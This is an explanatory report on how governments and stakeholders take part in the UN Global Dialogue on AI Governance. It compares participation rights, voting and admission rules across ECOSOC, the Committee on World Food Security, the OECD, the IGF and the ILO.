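# Consultative and substantive participation in an intergovernmental AI dialogue: how to design each and judge whether it worked

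## What an intergovernmental AI dialogue is and who takes part in it

The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Global Dialogue) is a yearly United Nations meeting where governments discuss with companies, researchers and civil society groups how to govern artificial intelligence. It is one of several intergovernmental AI dialogues, which are forums that governments convene and control, and where other participants can usually speak but not decide. The G7 group of advanced economies, the OECD and the hosts of the international AI summits run others. Of these, only the Global Dialogue lets all 193 UN member states take part. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and will meet again in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027.

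### The mandate

UN member states promised such a forum in the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology that they adopted in September 2024. The General Assembly created it by consensus on 26 August 2025 in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The resolution also created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts serve in a personal capacity, must disclose conflicts of interest and present a yearly report at the Global Dialogue.

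Paragraph 4 contains the mandate. The Global Dialogue is a platform "involving Governments and all relevant stakeholders", on which they discuss international cooperation and share best practices and lessons learned. A stakeholder, in this context, is a participant that is neither a government nor an intergovernmental body: a company, a civil society group, a university, a trade union or a technical body. The paragraph has seven subjects:

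- safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems
- gaps in capacity between countries, including access to AI applications and skills in high-performance computing
- the social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications of AI
- the interoperability of governance approaches, meaning how well different countries' rules work together
- human rights
- transparency, accountability and human oversight of AI systems
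- open-source software, open data and open AI models

The word "including" precedes the list, so the co-chairs have some room to add to it, but they cannot add military AI because the Assembly confined both the Panel and the Global Dialogue to the non-military domain in the preamble. That limit is hard to enforce when many people speak. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) that Secretary-General António Guterres used the opening in Geneva to renew a call for controls on autonomous weapons.

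Paragraph 5 sets the format. The Global Dialogue lasts up to two days, alternates between Geneva and New York, and takes place alongside an existing UN conference. The programme has three parts: a plenary for all kinds of participants, with a segment reserved for senior government speakers; a session at which the Panel presents its report; and thematic discussions. In the United Nations' *Draft Note on themes and structure of the Global Dialogue* (2026), the first co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, grouped the seven subjects into four clusters for the Geneva meeting. One cluster covered the implications of AI, and the others combined capacity-building with open-source software, safety with interoperability, and human rights with transparency and oversight.

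The Assembly gave the Global Dialogue no new money for staff, so support has to come from existing resources. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, four UN bodies form a joint secretariat: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO, the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, and the Executive Office of the Secretary-General. The same page gives official figures for Geneva of more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries and over 1,000 stakeholder entities. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, puts the number of participants at more than 4,200.

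### Two outputs, and who owns them

Each Global Dialogue ends with a summary by its two co-chairs. Under paragraph 7, the President of the General Assembly appoints the co-chairs for each meeting, one from a developing country and one from a developed country. They choose the main topics and write the summary without negotiating its wording with anyone. The Geneva summary, released on 8 September 2026, is 18 pages long, according to *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), a commentary from the Center on International Cooperation at New York University.

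In their summary, the co-chairs named four areas of emerging convergence. The first is that AI holds promise if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access. The second is that divides in computing power, data and skills persist, and closing them takes sustained investment. The third is that human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter throughout the life of an AI system. The fourth is that no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone. Few delegations would dispute these points, but the co-chairs also wrote that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", as the Center on International Cooperation (2026) reports in *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI*.

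The United Nations defends its decision to leave out negotiation, saying this lets every country take part on an equal footing. But Global Partners Digital points out in *UN AI Governance*, a guide for civil society groups, that a summary carries less political weight when governments have not negotiated it.

Common understandings are a different kind of text because governments have to agree on them. Under paragraph 8, the co-chairs of the second Global Dialogue are to hold "intergovernmental consultations to agree on common understandings" about which areas of international AI governance should have priority. The result will feed into a high-level review of the Compact, as well as later discussions. The consultations are to take into account the summaries of the previous Dialogues and contributions from other stakeholders.

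These clauses let stakeholders take part in the discussion but reserve the agreement for governments. Paragraph 4 includes stakeholders in the dialogue, and their formal position on the summary is much the same as that of governments, since both can speak and neither can amend what the co-chairs write. Under paragraph 8, however, governments agree on the common understandings, while stakeholders supply material for them. A proposal from a university or a company can reach the common understandings through a summary that mentions it or as a separate contribution, but governments make the final decision in both cases. Paragraph 8 does not prevent the co-chairs from hearing stakeholders during the consultations, but nobody is required to answer a contribution or explain why governments left it out.

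The United Nations says inclusion in the forum means a real chance to contribute and also "to see those contributions reflected in outcomes", but the Assembly's resolution secures only the chance to contribute. Whether contributions appear in the summary depends on the co-chairs, and whether they appear in the common understandings depends on 193 governments.

### The terms, with examples from Geneva

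Consultative participation means having the right to be heard by those who decide, but no role in writing or approving the outcome. The clearest example is the 1,532 written submissions that organisations and individuals sent before the Geneva meeting.

Substantive participation means having a role that can change the outcome directly, such as setting the agenda, drafting, proposing text, chairing, blocking or voting. In Geneva, the closest stakeholders came to this was co-chairing the thematic discussions. Each discussion was chaired by one member state and one stakeholder representative, who also helped design it, according to Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue*. Stakeholder co-chairs could influence which questions came up, but the two ambassadors still drafted the summary.

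The distinction between consultative and substantive participation is based on participants' rights, not their effect on the text. A well-argued submission may change the text more than a seat on the podium does, if the drafters are willing to listen.

In UN usage, an observer is a state or organisation that attends meetings without being a member. It can speak only as the rules allow and has no vote. The term is narrower than "stakeholder". Both intergovernmental organisations with UN observer status and companies without it could attend the Geneva meeting.

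Accreditation is how an organisation gets approval to attend. For Geneva, companies, universities and civil society groups had to upload a signed nomination letter on official letterhead, and the organisers reviewed every request. Individuals who did not represent an organisation were not eligible, according to the United Nations registration page.

A plenary is a meeting of all participants. One example was the "Dialogue of Dialogues" on the second afternoon in Geneva, where speakers drew together the results of the thematic sessions.

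A working group is a smaller body with a written mandate that prepares something for the plenary or for governments. The Assembly authorised the Scientific Panel to set up working groups but made no such provision for the Global Dialogue. Five civil society coalitions nevertheless propose one for the Dialogue in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). It would work on content authenticity and information integrity until the New York meeting, "with specific deliverables".

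A deliverable is a named product with a deadline and a recipient. The common understandings come closest to meeting this definition because they have a name, their recipient is the Compact review, and the date of that review serves as the deadline.

### What the participants want

Before the Geneva meeting, the organisers asked everyone who made a submission to choose up to four of the seven subjects as priorities. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The respondents were self-selected, so the results may not represent each group as a whole, but the governments' priority fits what they said elsewhere. More than 40 countries took part in the early consultations, and the United Nations Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026) reports that they consistently asked for practicality, a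 strong development focus and the inclusion of stakeholders as a core feature. Diplomats and others at the New York meeting warned against duplicating existing forums and drifting from the mandate.

Governments disagree despite those shared requests. The Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries, and China did not mention human rights in their joint statement in Geneva, and neither did Japan or Türkiye in theirs, according to a post on EJIL: Talk!. The EU, Australia and Uruguay based their statements on international human rights law, while the United States stressed adoption and economic growth. Access to the technology is a recurring theme across the statements and, in the post's view, the area where commitments are most likely.

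The fullest statement of what companies want comes from a trade association, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2026). It asked that industry take part "on equal footing with governments" and help set the agenda. It also wants the Global Dialogue to promote interoperable rules based on voluntary standards, without binding frameworks or negotiated outcomes. The requests for equal footing and no negotiation support each other, because governments lose most of what distinguishes them from other participants when nobody negotiates. Paragraph 8 already goes against CCIA on this point, since common understandings are by definition something that governments agree on.

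In April 2026, thirty-two civil society organisations signed a letter to the co-chairs, Derechos Digitales' *Multistakeholder Participation in the United Nations Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They asked for at least half of the speaking time in the sessions to go to non-governmental participants, for background documents seven working days ahead, and for published reports explaining what became of each contribution. They also proposed a civil society liaison who might assist the co-chairs with the summary. Of these proposals, only the last would move from consultative into substantive participation, and only slightly. After Geneva, the five coalitions in the Global Network Initiative report praised the co-chairs but found that direct exchange between governments and other participants remained limited.

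Researchers mostly want evidence to inform the dialogue. In Tech Policy Press' *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, the stakeholder co-lead of the safety session hoped the Geneva meeting would produce a shared commitment to building scientific consensus and connect AI safety assessments that have so far been done separately. Speakers at the February meeting in New York said the Panel's credibility depends on its insulation from political and commercial pressure.

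The smallest member state has a standing in the paragraph 8 consultations that the largest technology company lacks, but it may have only two or three diplomats to make use of it, far fewer people than the company has available. For this reason, participants at the United Nations Foundation meeting called for predictable consultation cycles and for hybrid formats that let officials join from their capitals. The Geneva programme partly addressed the problem by running no more than two thematic discussions at once and letting states speak through a regional group.

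### The calendar and the tasks it sets

The Assembly's President opened the process at a launch meeting on 25 September 2025 and appointed the first co-chairs on 31 October. They had eight months to prepare for the Geneva meeting and took another nine weeks after it to produce the summary. On 16 October 2026 the President appointed their successors, the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of the Republic of Korea, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page. The new co-chairs have about six and a half months to prepare for the New York meeting, and they must also complete the task in paragraph 8. If their summary also takes nine weeks, it will appear in early July, leaving governments two months to use it before the Compact review in September 2027.

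The review also matters because the Assembly may use it to decide, under paragraph 12, whether the Global Dialogue's terms of reference continue. The United Nations presents the Dialogue as a recurring annual mechanism, and paragraph 5 uses the word "annually", but the Assembly named venues only for 2026 and 2027. Participants in a July 2026 discussion among AI policy experts, which Tanner and colleagues summarise, concluded that the mandate currently covers only one more meeting. New York is therefore the occasion for the first agreed text and, quite possibly, the main evidence on which governments will judge the forum.

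Whoever designs a forum like this has to start with participants' rights, because most other choices depend on what each kind of participant may do. The next step is to decide who is admitted and consider who can afford to come. Safeguards against capture follow, to prevent a participant from steering a public process towards its own interest and away from the purpose of the process. Once the organisers know who will take part and on what terms, they can run a consultation whose effect people can trace, plan a plenary in which delegations do more than read out statements, and give working groups something definite to produce. They then have to get the results into the text that governments agree, and find out whether the participation changed it.

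## Deciding what each kind of participant may do

### Participation and consultation in the UN Charter

The distinction between consultative and substantive participation dates from the founding of the UN. In Chapter X of the United Nations Charter, governments set up the Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC), which now has 54 elected member states, and set rules for involving non-members. Article 69 requires the Council to invite any other UN member to participate without a vote when a matter particularly concerns that country. Article 70 allows it to arrange for specialised agencies such as UNESCO to participate without a vote. For non-governmental organisations (NGOs), Article 71 instead allows the Council to make "suitable arrangements for consultation".

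Member states later confirmed that the difference was intentional. In paragraph 18 of ECOSOC's *Consultative relationship between the United Nations and non-governmental organizations* (1996), the resolution that governs NGO status at the UN, they called the distinction fundamental and ruled out giving NGOs the same participation rights as agencies or states outside the Council.

None of these outsiders has a vote, but the rules of procedure that ECOSOC (1983) laid down for its commissions give them different rights. Under rule 69, a state that does not belong to a commission may submit proposals, and the commission votes on them if any member asks. Specialised agencies have the same right under rule 71. Under rules 75 and 76, NGOs may send observers to public meetings, and the commission may consult them.

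Participants here have the right to submit text, while those who are only consulted do not. A non-member state can write a paragraph and have the secretariat circulate it, but it needs a member to bring the paragraph to a vote. An NGO with the same paragraph has to persuade a member to adopt it as its own, and that member can change the wording first. Governments preparing the World Summit on the Information Society, which met in 2003 and 2005, gave a similar right to the European Community, which is not a state. It could submit proposals but not vote, and under the WSIS committee's rules any state could ask for a vote on them.

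Article 71 applies only to ECOSOC. SUNS (1996), a news service on development negotiations, pointed out that the Charter makes no provision for NGOs in other areas of UN work. In July 1996 ECOSOC (1996) recommended that the General Assembly examine NGO participation across the whole UN. The Assembly created the Global Dialogue, so Article 71 did not oblige it to limit stakeholders to consultation. It could have let them propose text, but it admitted them to the discussion without listing their rights, so the co-chairs can be generous or strict about what they allow.

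### What consultative status allows

ECOSOC has three levels of status for NGOs. General status is for large organisations that work on most of the Council's subjects and whose members come from many countries and major segments of society. Special status is for those with expertise in only a few of its fields. The Roster is for organisations that can make occasional useful contributions. The criteria suit membership bodies, so a company would normally take part in ECOSOC through a trade association, whereas companies could register for the Geneva Dialogue in their own names.

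All three groups receive the provisional agenda, but only organisations with general status may propose an item for it. At a commission, the organisation must notify the Secretary-General at least 63 days before the session and submit the proposal with its documents at least 49 days before. The item then needs a two-thirds majority of the commission's members present and voting. At the Council, the organisation asks the Committee on NGOs, a group of member states, to request that the Secretary-General add the item.

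Organisations with general or special status may observe any public meeting, while those on the Roster may attend when the subject falls within their field. The Secretary-General circulates written statements in full if they are no longer than 2,000 words for organisations with general status, or 500 words at the Council and 1,500 at its commissions for those with special status. An organisation that writes more has to supply a summary. Roster organisations may submit statements only by invitation.

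Speaking depends more on permission. The Committee on NGOs recommends which organisations with general status should address the Council and on which items. If the Council approves, each may make one statement. An organisation with special status can address the Council only if no subsidiary body covers its field. Commissions are more flexible. Organisations with either status can request a consultation, and a commission can also hear Roster organisations if the Secretary-General recommends it.

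No level of status includes the right to see a draft resolution, amend it or receive an answer. For UN conferences, member states added in paragraph 50 that active participation by NGOs "does not entail a negotiating role".

Member states gave two reasons for consulting: to obtain expert advice, and to let organisations that represent important parts of public opinion express their views. These purposes call for different procedures. A short statement is enough to register an opinion, but 500 words is too little to explain how an evaluation of an AI system works and where it could mislead. Paragraph 39 allows a commission to ask a competent organisation for a special study, to which the word limits do not apply. A forum that wants technical help would do better to request such studies than to collect more statements.

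One of the original reasons for limiting access also has little force for the AI dialogue. In paragraph 19, member states warned against turning ECOSOC from a coordinating body into a general forum for discussion. The Global Dialogue is designed to be a forum for discussion, so although its organisers still have to divide up two days of meeting time, they cannot argue that stakeholders would distract governments from some other task.

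### Nine rights in six bodies

The Committee on World Food Security (CFS), an intergovernmental committee that meets at the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) in Rome, gives non-governmental participants a larger role than ECOSOC does, but no vote. After food prices rose sharply in 2007 and 2008, its member states rewrote the rules on who could take part. They approved the new text in October 2009, and FAO's *Report of the Thirty-fifth Session of the Committee on World Food Security* (2010) contains it.

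The reform divides those present into members, participants and observers. The members are states and the European Union. Participants include UN agencies, civil society groups, agricultural research bodies, the World Bank, business associations and philanthropic foundations. They may speak in plenary, help prepare documents and agendas, and submit and present formal proposals. Observers may speak if the chair invites them. Only members vote, take decisions and draft the final report.

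Participants can also take part in the preparations. A Bureau of twelve member states and a chairperson runs the committee between sessions, assisted by an Advisory Group of participants. Under FAO's *Rules of Procedure of the Committee on World Food Security*, members of this group may propose issues, and the Bureau must consult the group when it prepares the agenda. But the chair of the CFS (2025) has proposed to the Bureau that only FAO and two other UN food agencies hold permanent seats in the group. The civil society, business and foundation groups would be among nine "ad-hoc participants", whose mandate the rules limit to one topic or activity and a set period.

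In 1962, the Council of the OECD, a group of mostly high-income countries, recognised two official advisory bodies, Business at OECD and the Trade Union Advisory Committee. Both comment on drafts and send speakers to committee meetings, but under the OECD's founding convention only member countries make decisions, normally by mutual agreement. The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) is an open yearly UN meeting on internet policy that governments created in the Tunis Agenda of 2005. The International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency that sets labour standards, gives non-government participants the most power of the three, because employers and workers can vote.

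The table lists nine rights, roughly from weakest to strongest. "In practice" means that organisers have allowed something that no rule requires them to allow.

| Right | ECOSOC: NGOs with status | Global Dialogue: stakeholders | OECD: business and union committees | IGF: everyone | CFS: participants | ILO: employer and worker delegates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attend | Public meetings; Roster in its field | Yes, after approval | When a committee invites them | Yes, after registration | Yes, within a seat quota | Yes |
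| Submit papers | Yes, with word limits; Roster by invitation | In practice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Speak | With permission | Yes, outside the government segment | When invited | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| See drafts | No right | No right | In practice | No negotiated text | Yes, meeting documents | Yes |
| Propose text | No; general status may propose agenda items | No right | Comments only | Sessions, not decisions | Yes | Yes |
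| Sit in the drafting group | No | No | Some expert groups, in practice | No negotiated text | Not for the final report | Yes, in committees |
| Co-chair | No | Thematic discussions, in practice | No general right | Sessions, in practice | No | One vice-president from each group |
| Block | No | No | No | Nothing to block | No | Only with allies |
| Vote | No | No | No | Nobody votes | No | Yes |

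Participants do not always gain these rights in this order. A country in a body that works by consensus can block a text without voting. The ILO's employers have a vote but cannot block a convention alone. In Geneva, stakeholders co-chaired thematic discussions but had no right to see the draft summary.

Much of the Global Dialogue column describes practice rather than written rules. Global Partners Digital rates the forum "partly open" and advises civil society groups not to assume that a place at one session guarantees one at the next. The same caution applies to written submissions and stakeholder co-chairs. Neither is in the resolution, so the new co-chairs could drop both without breaking a rule.

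The ECOSOC and CFS columns differ most in the middle rows of the table. In both bodies only states make decisions, but in the CFS a farmers' organisation can help prepare a document and submit its own wording under its own name. This makes the CFS the clearest precedent for a forum whose governments want more than comments from stakeholders but are unwilling to share the vote.

### How votes for employers and workers change the outcome

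Each ILO member sends four delegates to the yearly International Labour Conference. Two represent the government, one the country's employers and one its workers. They vote individually, so a worker delegate can oppose the government that nominated them. A convention, the ILO's form of treaty, needs two thirds of the votes cast to be adopted, under Article 21 and an earlier article of the ILO constitution.

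Suppose 100 members attend, everybody votes, and each group votes as a bloc. Governments have 200 of the 400 votes, employers 100 and workers 100, and a convention needs 267 to pass.

- Governments alone have 50% of the votes and fail.
- Governments with either employers or workers have 75% and succeed.
- Employers alone have 25% and cannot block. They need 134 votes against the text, so 34 government delegates, or 17 governments, have to join them. As a general rule, they need slightly more than a sixth of the governments.
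- Employers and workers together have 50%. They can block any convention, and with the votes of 34 governments they can adopt one against the other 66.

The last result follows from the arithmetic but would trouble most foreign ministries. They can tolerate it because, under Article 20, a convention adopted by a conference vote binds only the members that ratify it. Governments can therefore share the power to write a labour standard without giving up the power to decide whether to accept it.

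A recent vote illustrates both halves of this bargain. On 12 June 2026 the conference adopted Convention 193, on work arranged through digital platforms, by 406 votes to 8 with 36 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026). The votes in favour were 98% of those cast for or against. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *ILO adopts historic binding international employment standards for platform workers* reports that the US representative told delegates the United States did not support a prescriptive binding convention in fast-changing parts of the economy. The United States can stay outside the convention, which becomes enforceable in a country only after ratification, as Eurofound's *Adoption of ILO Convention No. 193 (12 June 2026)* (2026) explains.

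A year earlier, delegates had been much more divided over whether to prepare a binding convention at all. The vote was 1,480 to 1,064, according to *Is this a giant leap in the making*, an account by CICOPA, an international organisation of cooperatives. The totals far exceed the number of people in the room because ILO committees weight votes so that governments, employers and workers each hold a third. A simple majority decides, so employers and workers can together outvote all the governments. The 58% majority in 2025 was enough to start drafting a convention but would have been too small to adopt one. The higher threshold for adoption gave supporters a reason to look for votes outside their own group. The rise to 98% does not measure how many people changed their minds, because delegates voted on different questions in the two years.

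Other rules stop governments from undoing the balance. Under Article 4 of the ILO constitution, if a government nominates only an employer or only a worker, that person may speak but not vote, so a government cannot gain a vote by sending a friendly employer without a worker. The conference can also refuse a delegate by a two-thirds vote if it finds the nomination improper. *ILO Platform Workers Convention 2026 Explained* (2026), from the global union federation IndustriALL, covers a challenge to Belarus's delegation.

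Employers and workers also influence the agenda. The Governing Body, which sets it, has 28 government, 14 employer and 14 worker members under Article 7 of the ILO constitution. Under Article 14, it must consider suggestions from representative employers' and workers' organisations.

This structure would be difficult to copy for AI. Nearly every country has employers and workers, whose interests often conflict, and both groups usually have organisations that can name a delegate. Large AI developers are concentrated in a few countries, so if each country sent one company delegate, most of the delegates would represent firms that buy AI systems. It is also unclear who would sit opposite them, because trade unions, consumer groups, researchers and human rights organisations all have a claim to that seat and do not agree on everything. The ILO shows that non-state votes are workable, but its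 structure depends on two constituencies that already existed in 1919.

### Formal and real authority

Voting rights only partly determine who shapes a text. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. An adviser whose advice the deciders routinely follow has real authority without a vote.

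Their model has one decider, one adviser and several possible projects. Some projects are so bad that choosing blindly is worse than doing nothing. The decider finds out what the projects are worth with probability *E*, and the adviser does so with probability *e*. If the decider is informed, they choose their own favourite. If only the adviser is informed, the adviser recommends the project they like best, and the decider accepts because it still beats doing nothing. If both are ignorant, nothing happens. The adviser's real authority is therefore

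*e* × (1 − *E*).

Suppose a diplomat has a 20% chance of understanding a technical question without help, and an adviser has an 80% chance. The diplomat decides 20% of the time, the adviser in effect decides 64% (0.8 × 0.8), and nobody decides the remaining 16%. If the ministry sends a specialist instead, raising the diplomat's chance to 40%, the adviser's share falls to 48%, even though the rules are the same.

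In the model, the adviser benefits from becoming informed only when the decider is not, so the return on the adviser's work is proportional to 1 − *E*. A decider who checks everything keeps control but gives the adviser less reason to investigate. If the decider hands over the formal right to decide, the adviser works harder, but the decider can no longer overrule the adviser.

Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how closely their interests align. Suppose the diplomat values their own favourite option at 1 and the adviser's favourite at 0.7. With the probabilities above, keeping the decision is worth 0.2 + (0.64 × 0.7), or about 0.65, to the diplomat. If the adviser decides whenever informed, and the diplomat decides otherwise, the value is (0.8 × 0.7) + (0.2 × 0.2), or 0.60. Delegation would become worthwhile only if the adviser's chance of being informed rose from 80% to about 90%.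 If their interests were closer, a smaller increase would be enough.

The result fits the situation of small delegations. A mission with two or three diplomats cannot master seven subjects, so whoever explains the interoperability of AI rules to them has considerable real authority. A company or institute that briefs 30 such missions may influence the common understandings more than several governments that send their own statements. This is one reason Global Partners Digital advises civil society groups to approach national delegations and not rely on the meeting alone.

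Equal formal rights can likewise hide unequal real authority. After the CFS opened to outside participants, the business delegation at its yearly session grew from one person in 2010 to 170 in 2016, according to the Private Sector Mechanism's *CFS Advisory Group Reporting Exercise 2017* (2022). In 2017 the same group held 18 bilateral meetings with member states and a dinner that 58 ambassadors attended. Business still had no vote. These figures indicate that companies thought influence was worth paying for even without one, though they don't prove that governments changed their positions.

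The decider can end an adviser's real authority at any time. A civil society group whose wording a minister has used for years has no remedy when the next minister prefers someone else's. Formal rights matter most when the deciders would rather not listen. The model has a single decider, but common understandings need agreement among many governments that may trust different advisers, so an adviser's 64% in the model does not carry over to the final text. The model also leaves out advisers who slant the facts to get the result they prefer, which is a problem of capture.

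### Should governments keep the decision to themselves?

Defenders of the intergovernmental rule first point to accountability. Governments pass the laws, pay for the programmes and answer at home for what they signed. Companies answer to their shareholders and research institutes to their funders, and neither has to carry out a promise such as capacity-building in Senegal.

Critics reply that many governments do not answer to voters, and that voters in democracies rarely hear what their diplomats agreed in Geneva. They can add that companies as well as governments will have to carry out many AI rules. Both points are fair, but neither shows that a stakeholder vote would be more accountable. A citizen of an authoritarian state has no more control over a foreign technology company than over their own government. The critics do show that governments should hear from people whom their official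 delegations do not represent.

Equality between states is a stronger argument, especially for developing countries. ETC Group's *Report Card from Reform School*, an account by a campaigning organisation, describes how, during the CFS reform, the Group of 77 and China preferred FAO's rule of one country, one vote to the weighted voting of other food agencies and financial institutions. Votes for stakeholders could dilute that equality. If each of the more than 1,000 stakeholder entities that came to Geneva had one vote alongside the 193 member states, governments would have about 16% of the total. Organisations from rich countries can afford to attend in larger numbers, so those countries would probably gain a second set of votes.

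The ILO avoids this by giving every country the same four votes, however many companies it has. Equal votes still do not give states equal influence when one sends 40 officials and another sends two. The remedy for a small mission is staff, travel money and advice it can trust. Giving votes to outside organisations would not help it and might reduce its influence.

The third objection is that civil society groups appoint themselves. Anyone can found an organisation and claim to speak for the users of AI. ECOSOC addresses this by requiring an organisation to have a democratically adopted constitution, authority to speak for its members and a way for them to control its policies, usually by voting. Most of its money should come from members, or it has to explain why not. The Council's NGO committee applies these tests, but its members are governments, which can also use the committee to keep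 out critics.

Members of the CFS instead invited civil society organisations to set up their own coordinating body and choose their own representatives, with priority for the groups that hunger affects most. At the ILO, governments must choose the employer and worker delegates in agreement with the most representative organisations in the country. Designers can therefore reduce self-appointment, though no method removes it.

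It is also a problem only for some roles. An organisation that claims to represent people should be able to show that those people chose it. A laboratory that reports how often a safety test fails does not need members, because others can check its results. ECOSOC's criteria already allow for both kinds, since an organisation can qualify through "recognised standing" in its field or through its representative character.

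The three arguments support leaving final approval with governments. They are much weaker as reasons to withhold drafts or refuse proposals, because states can still vote a proposal down. The CFS has worked this way since the reform. In 2024 it prepared its recommendations on inequality through several rounds of consultation and two rounds of negotiation. The CSIPM, the committee's mechanism for civil society and Indigenous peoples, took part, and the plenary of states then endorsed the text.

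The opposite worry is that participants are involved enough to lend a text legitimacy but have too little power to change it. A coalition of civil society groups rejected CFS guidelines on food systems soon after the committee adopted them, alleging undue corporate influence, according to Devex's *Civil society rejects UN committee's food systems reform guidelines*. The groups could make proposals but could not block adoption. One committee rule helps in such cases by having the chairperson's summary record minority views alongside the agreed report. A participant that loses can then show that it disagreed, and governments cannot present its attendance as support.

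### When there is nothing to decide

A participant's rights matter only as much as the decisions they apply to. The IGF is the most equal of the six bodies, since a student and a minister may both speak and neither has a vote. It can treat them equally because it decides very little. Governments designed it in 2005 as a non-binding process without oversight powers, so even a government cannot use its rights there to set a rule. Ideas from the forum may well later enter a law or a technical standard, but their influence then comes from the institution that adopts them.

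The same limit applies to the Global Dialogue's yearly summary, which neither governments nor NGOs can amend. The trade association CCIA asked for equal footing and for no negotiated outcomes. If it got both, industry would have an equal share in a discussion that makes no decisions.

For stakeholders, this changes which rights are worth asking for. The chance to comment on a draft of the common understandings is low in the table, but the draft feeds into the Compact review. A place on another panel in New York is more visible but probably matters less. Organisers choose which of these rights to grant, and they can give out panel seats with little political difficulty and then describe the forum as inclusive.

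### Matching roles to tasks

A workable rule is to give each participant the weakest right that still lets it contribute what the task needs from it. Under this rule, only those who must carry out the result and answer for it can approve it, and participants can veto only their own commitments. To apply the rule, the organisers have to specify the task before they discuss who gets a seat.

To choose topics, organisers need a wide range of views. Written submissions and a right to propose agenda items are enough for this, and a short length limit on submissions is reasonable. For a technical question, the co-chairs should commission a long, detailed paper from people who know the subject, as ECOSOC's commissions can. The writers do not need a role in the decision that follows.

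Drafting a test method or a reporting template requires joint authorship, because an engineer who will run the test can see that a sentence is unworkable before a diplomat can. Stakeholders should therefore be full members of the drafting group and co-chair it where they have the expertise, while governments decide afterwards whether to use what the group produces. If the document includes a promise by a company, such as sharing incident reports, that company has to consent to it, but it should not be able to stop others from promising more.

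The common understandings are a statement of governments' priorities, and only governments should approve them. Stakeholders can still improve the wording and point out omissions, but to do so they need to see a draft and propose changes while delegations can still act on them. Delegations may then hold closed drafting sessions, provided they receive the proposals before those sessions begin.

Paragraph 8 leaves the co-chairs room to let stakeholders propose amendments. They could borrow the rule that ECOSOC's commissions already apply to states without a vote. Any stakeholder could submit an amendment of, say, 100 words, and the co-chairs would put it before all delegations if one government asked. That would keep the number of proposals manageable, and an organisation that found no sponsor among 193 governments would learn early that its wording had no chance of agreement.

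## Deciding who is admitted and who can afford to come

The rights to speak and to propose text help only people who can get into the meeting. Organisers control entry through accreditation, but travel costs, visas and language barriers also keep out people the organisers have not refused.

### Five methods of admission

Forums use five main methods, often in combination.

| Method | Who can exclude whom | Published reasons | Appeal |
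|---|---|---|---|
| Open registration | Organisers can refuse any applicant | Seldom | Usually none |
| Existing UN accreditation | States on ECOSOC's Committee on NGOs can refuse or delay an NGO | Members question applicants in public but need not justify a delay | The full Council can overrule the committee |
| No-objection procedure | Any government can exclude any organisation on the list | Optional | Usually none |
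| Selection by the host | The host leaves out whomever it does not invite | No | None |
| Selection by constituencies | Each group's own organisations decide who represents it | Depends on the group's rules | Depends on the group's rules |

The Internet Governance Forum uses open registration, which requires the least from applicants and gives governments no veto. This method favours people who live nearby or have a travel budget, so attendees may still be unrepresentative.

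Admitting only organisations that have consultative status with ECOSOC saves organisers from vetting thousands of applicants. But it excludes companies and most universities, which do not have that status, and any group that the 19 states on the Committee on NGOs have already kept out.

Under a no-objection procedure, the secretariat circulates a list of applicants to all governments for a fixed period, and any government can remove a name by objecting. If each of 193 governments independently had a 0.1% chance of objecting to an organisation, its chance of admission would be about 82% (0.999^193). If each had a 1% chance of objecting, that would fall to 14%. Real objections are not independent, since a human rights group is likely to offend the governments it criticises and few others. Its admission then depends on the most hostile government, however many others want to hear from it.

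Some applicants are fronts for a government or a company, which is a reason to let governments raise objections and present evidence. Supporters of the procedure can argue that governments will agree to invite a wide range of organisations only if each can keep out the few it considers fraudulent or hostile. But the risk of admitting fronts does not justify letting a single objection settle the matter or letting the objector keep its reasons secret.

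Summit hosts commonly choose who attends. Tanner and colleagues report that France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Salesforce, Meta and Mistral AI to the G7 summit in June 2026. The ITU's AI for Good Global Commission, a separate body from the Global Dialogue, also chose its members by invitation. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that its 40 or more members include heads of state and technology executives but nobody from civil society or academia. Because organisations that were never invited have no decision to appeal, critics could only write an open letter.

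When constituencies choose their own representatives, as civil society does at the Committee on World Food Security, governments can no longer pick agreeable critics. This requires a body that the constituency accepts. In AI governance, the five civil society coalitions that reported jointly on Geneva could start one, but they would have to open it to groups outside their own networks. Companies and researchers would need separate arrangements.

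### How governments have used their power to exclude

A no-objection procedure lets a single government exclude an organisation, as happened in the UN working group on cyber security, which met from 2021 to 2025. In April 2022 governments agreed to admit NGOs with consultative status and to put other organisations through the procedure. A government that objected had to tell the chair but did not have to explain why. Before the July 2022 session, Russia blocked 27 organisations and Ukraine blocked five. The chair also held informal meetings with stakeholders, but excluded organisations still could not take part in the formal sessions.

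Governments kept the no-objection rule for the permanent Global Mechanism that succeeded the working group in 2026, so one state can still keep out an organisation that the other 192 would accept.

Governments used the same two routes in the negotiations on the UN cybercrime convention, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024. NGOs with consultative status could register, while other NGOs, companies and universities went on a list that was open to objections.

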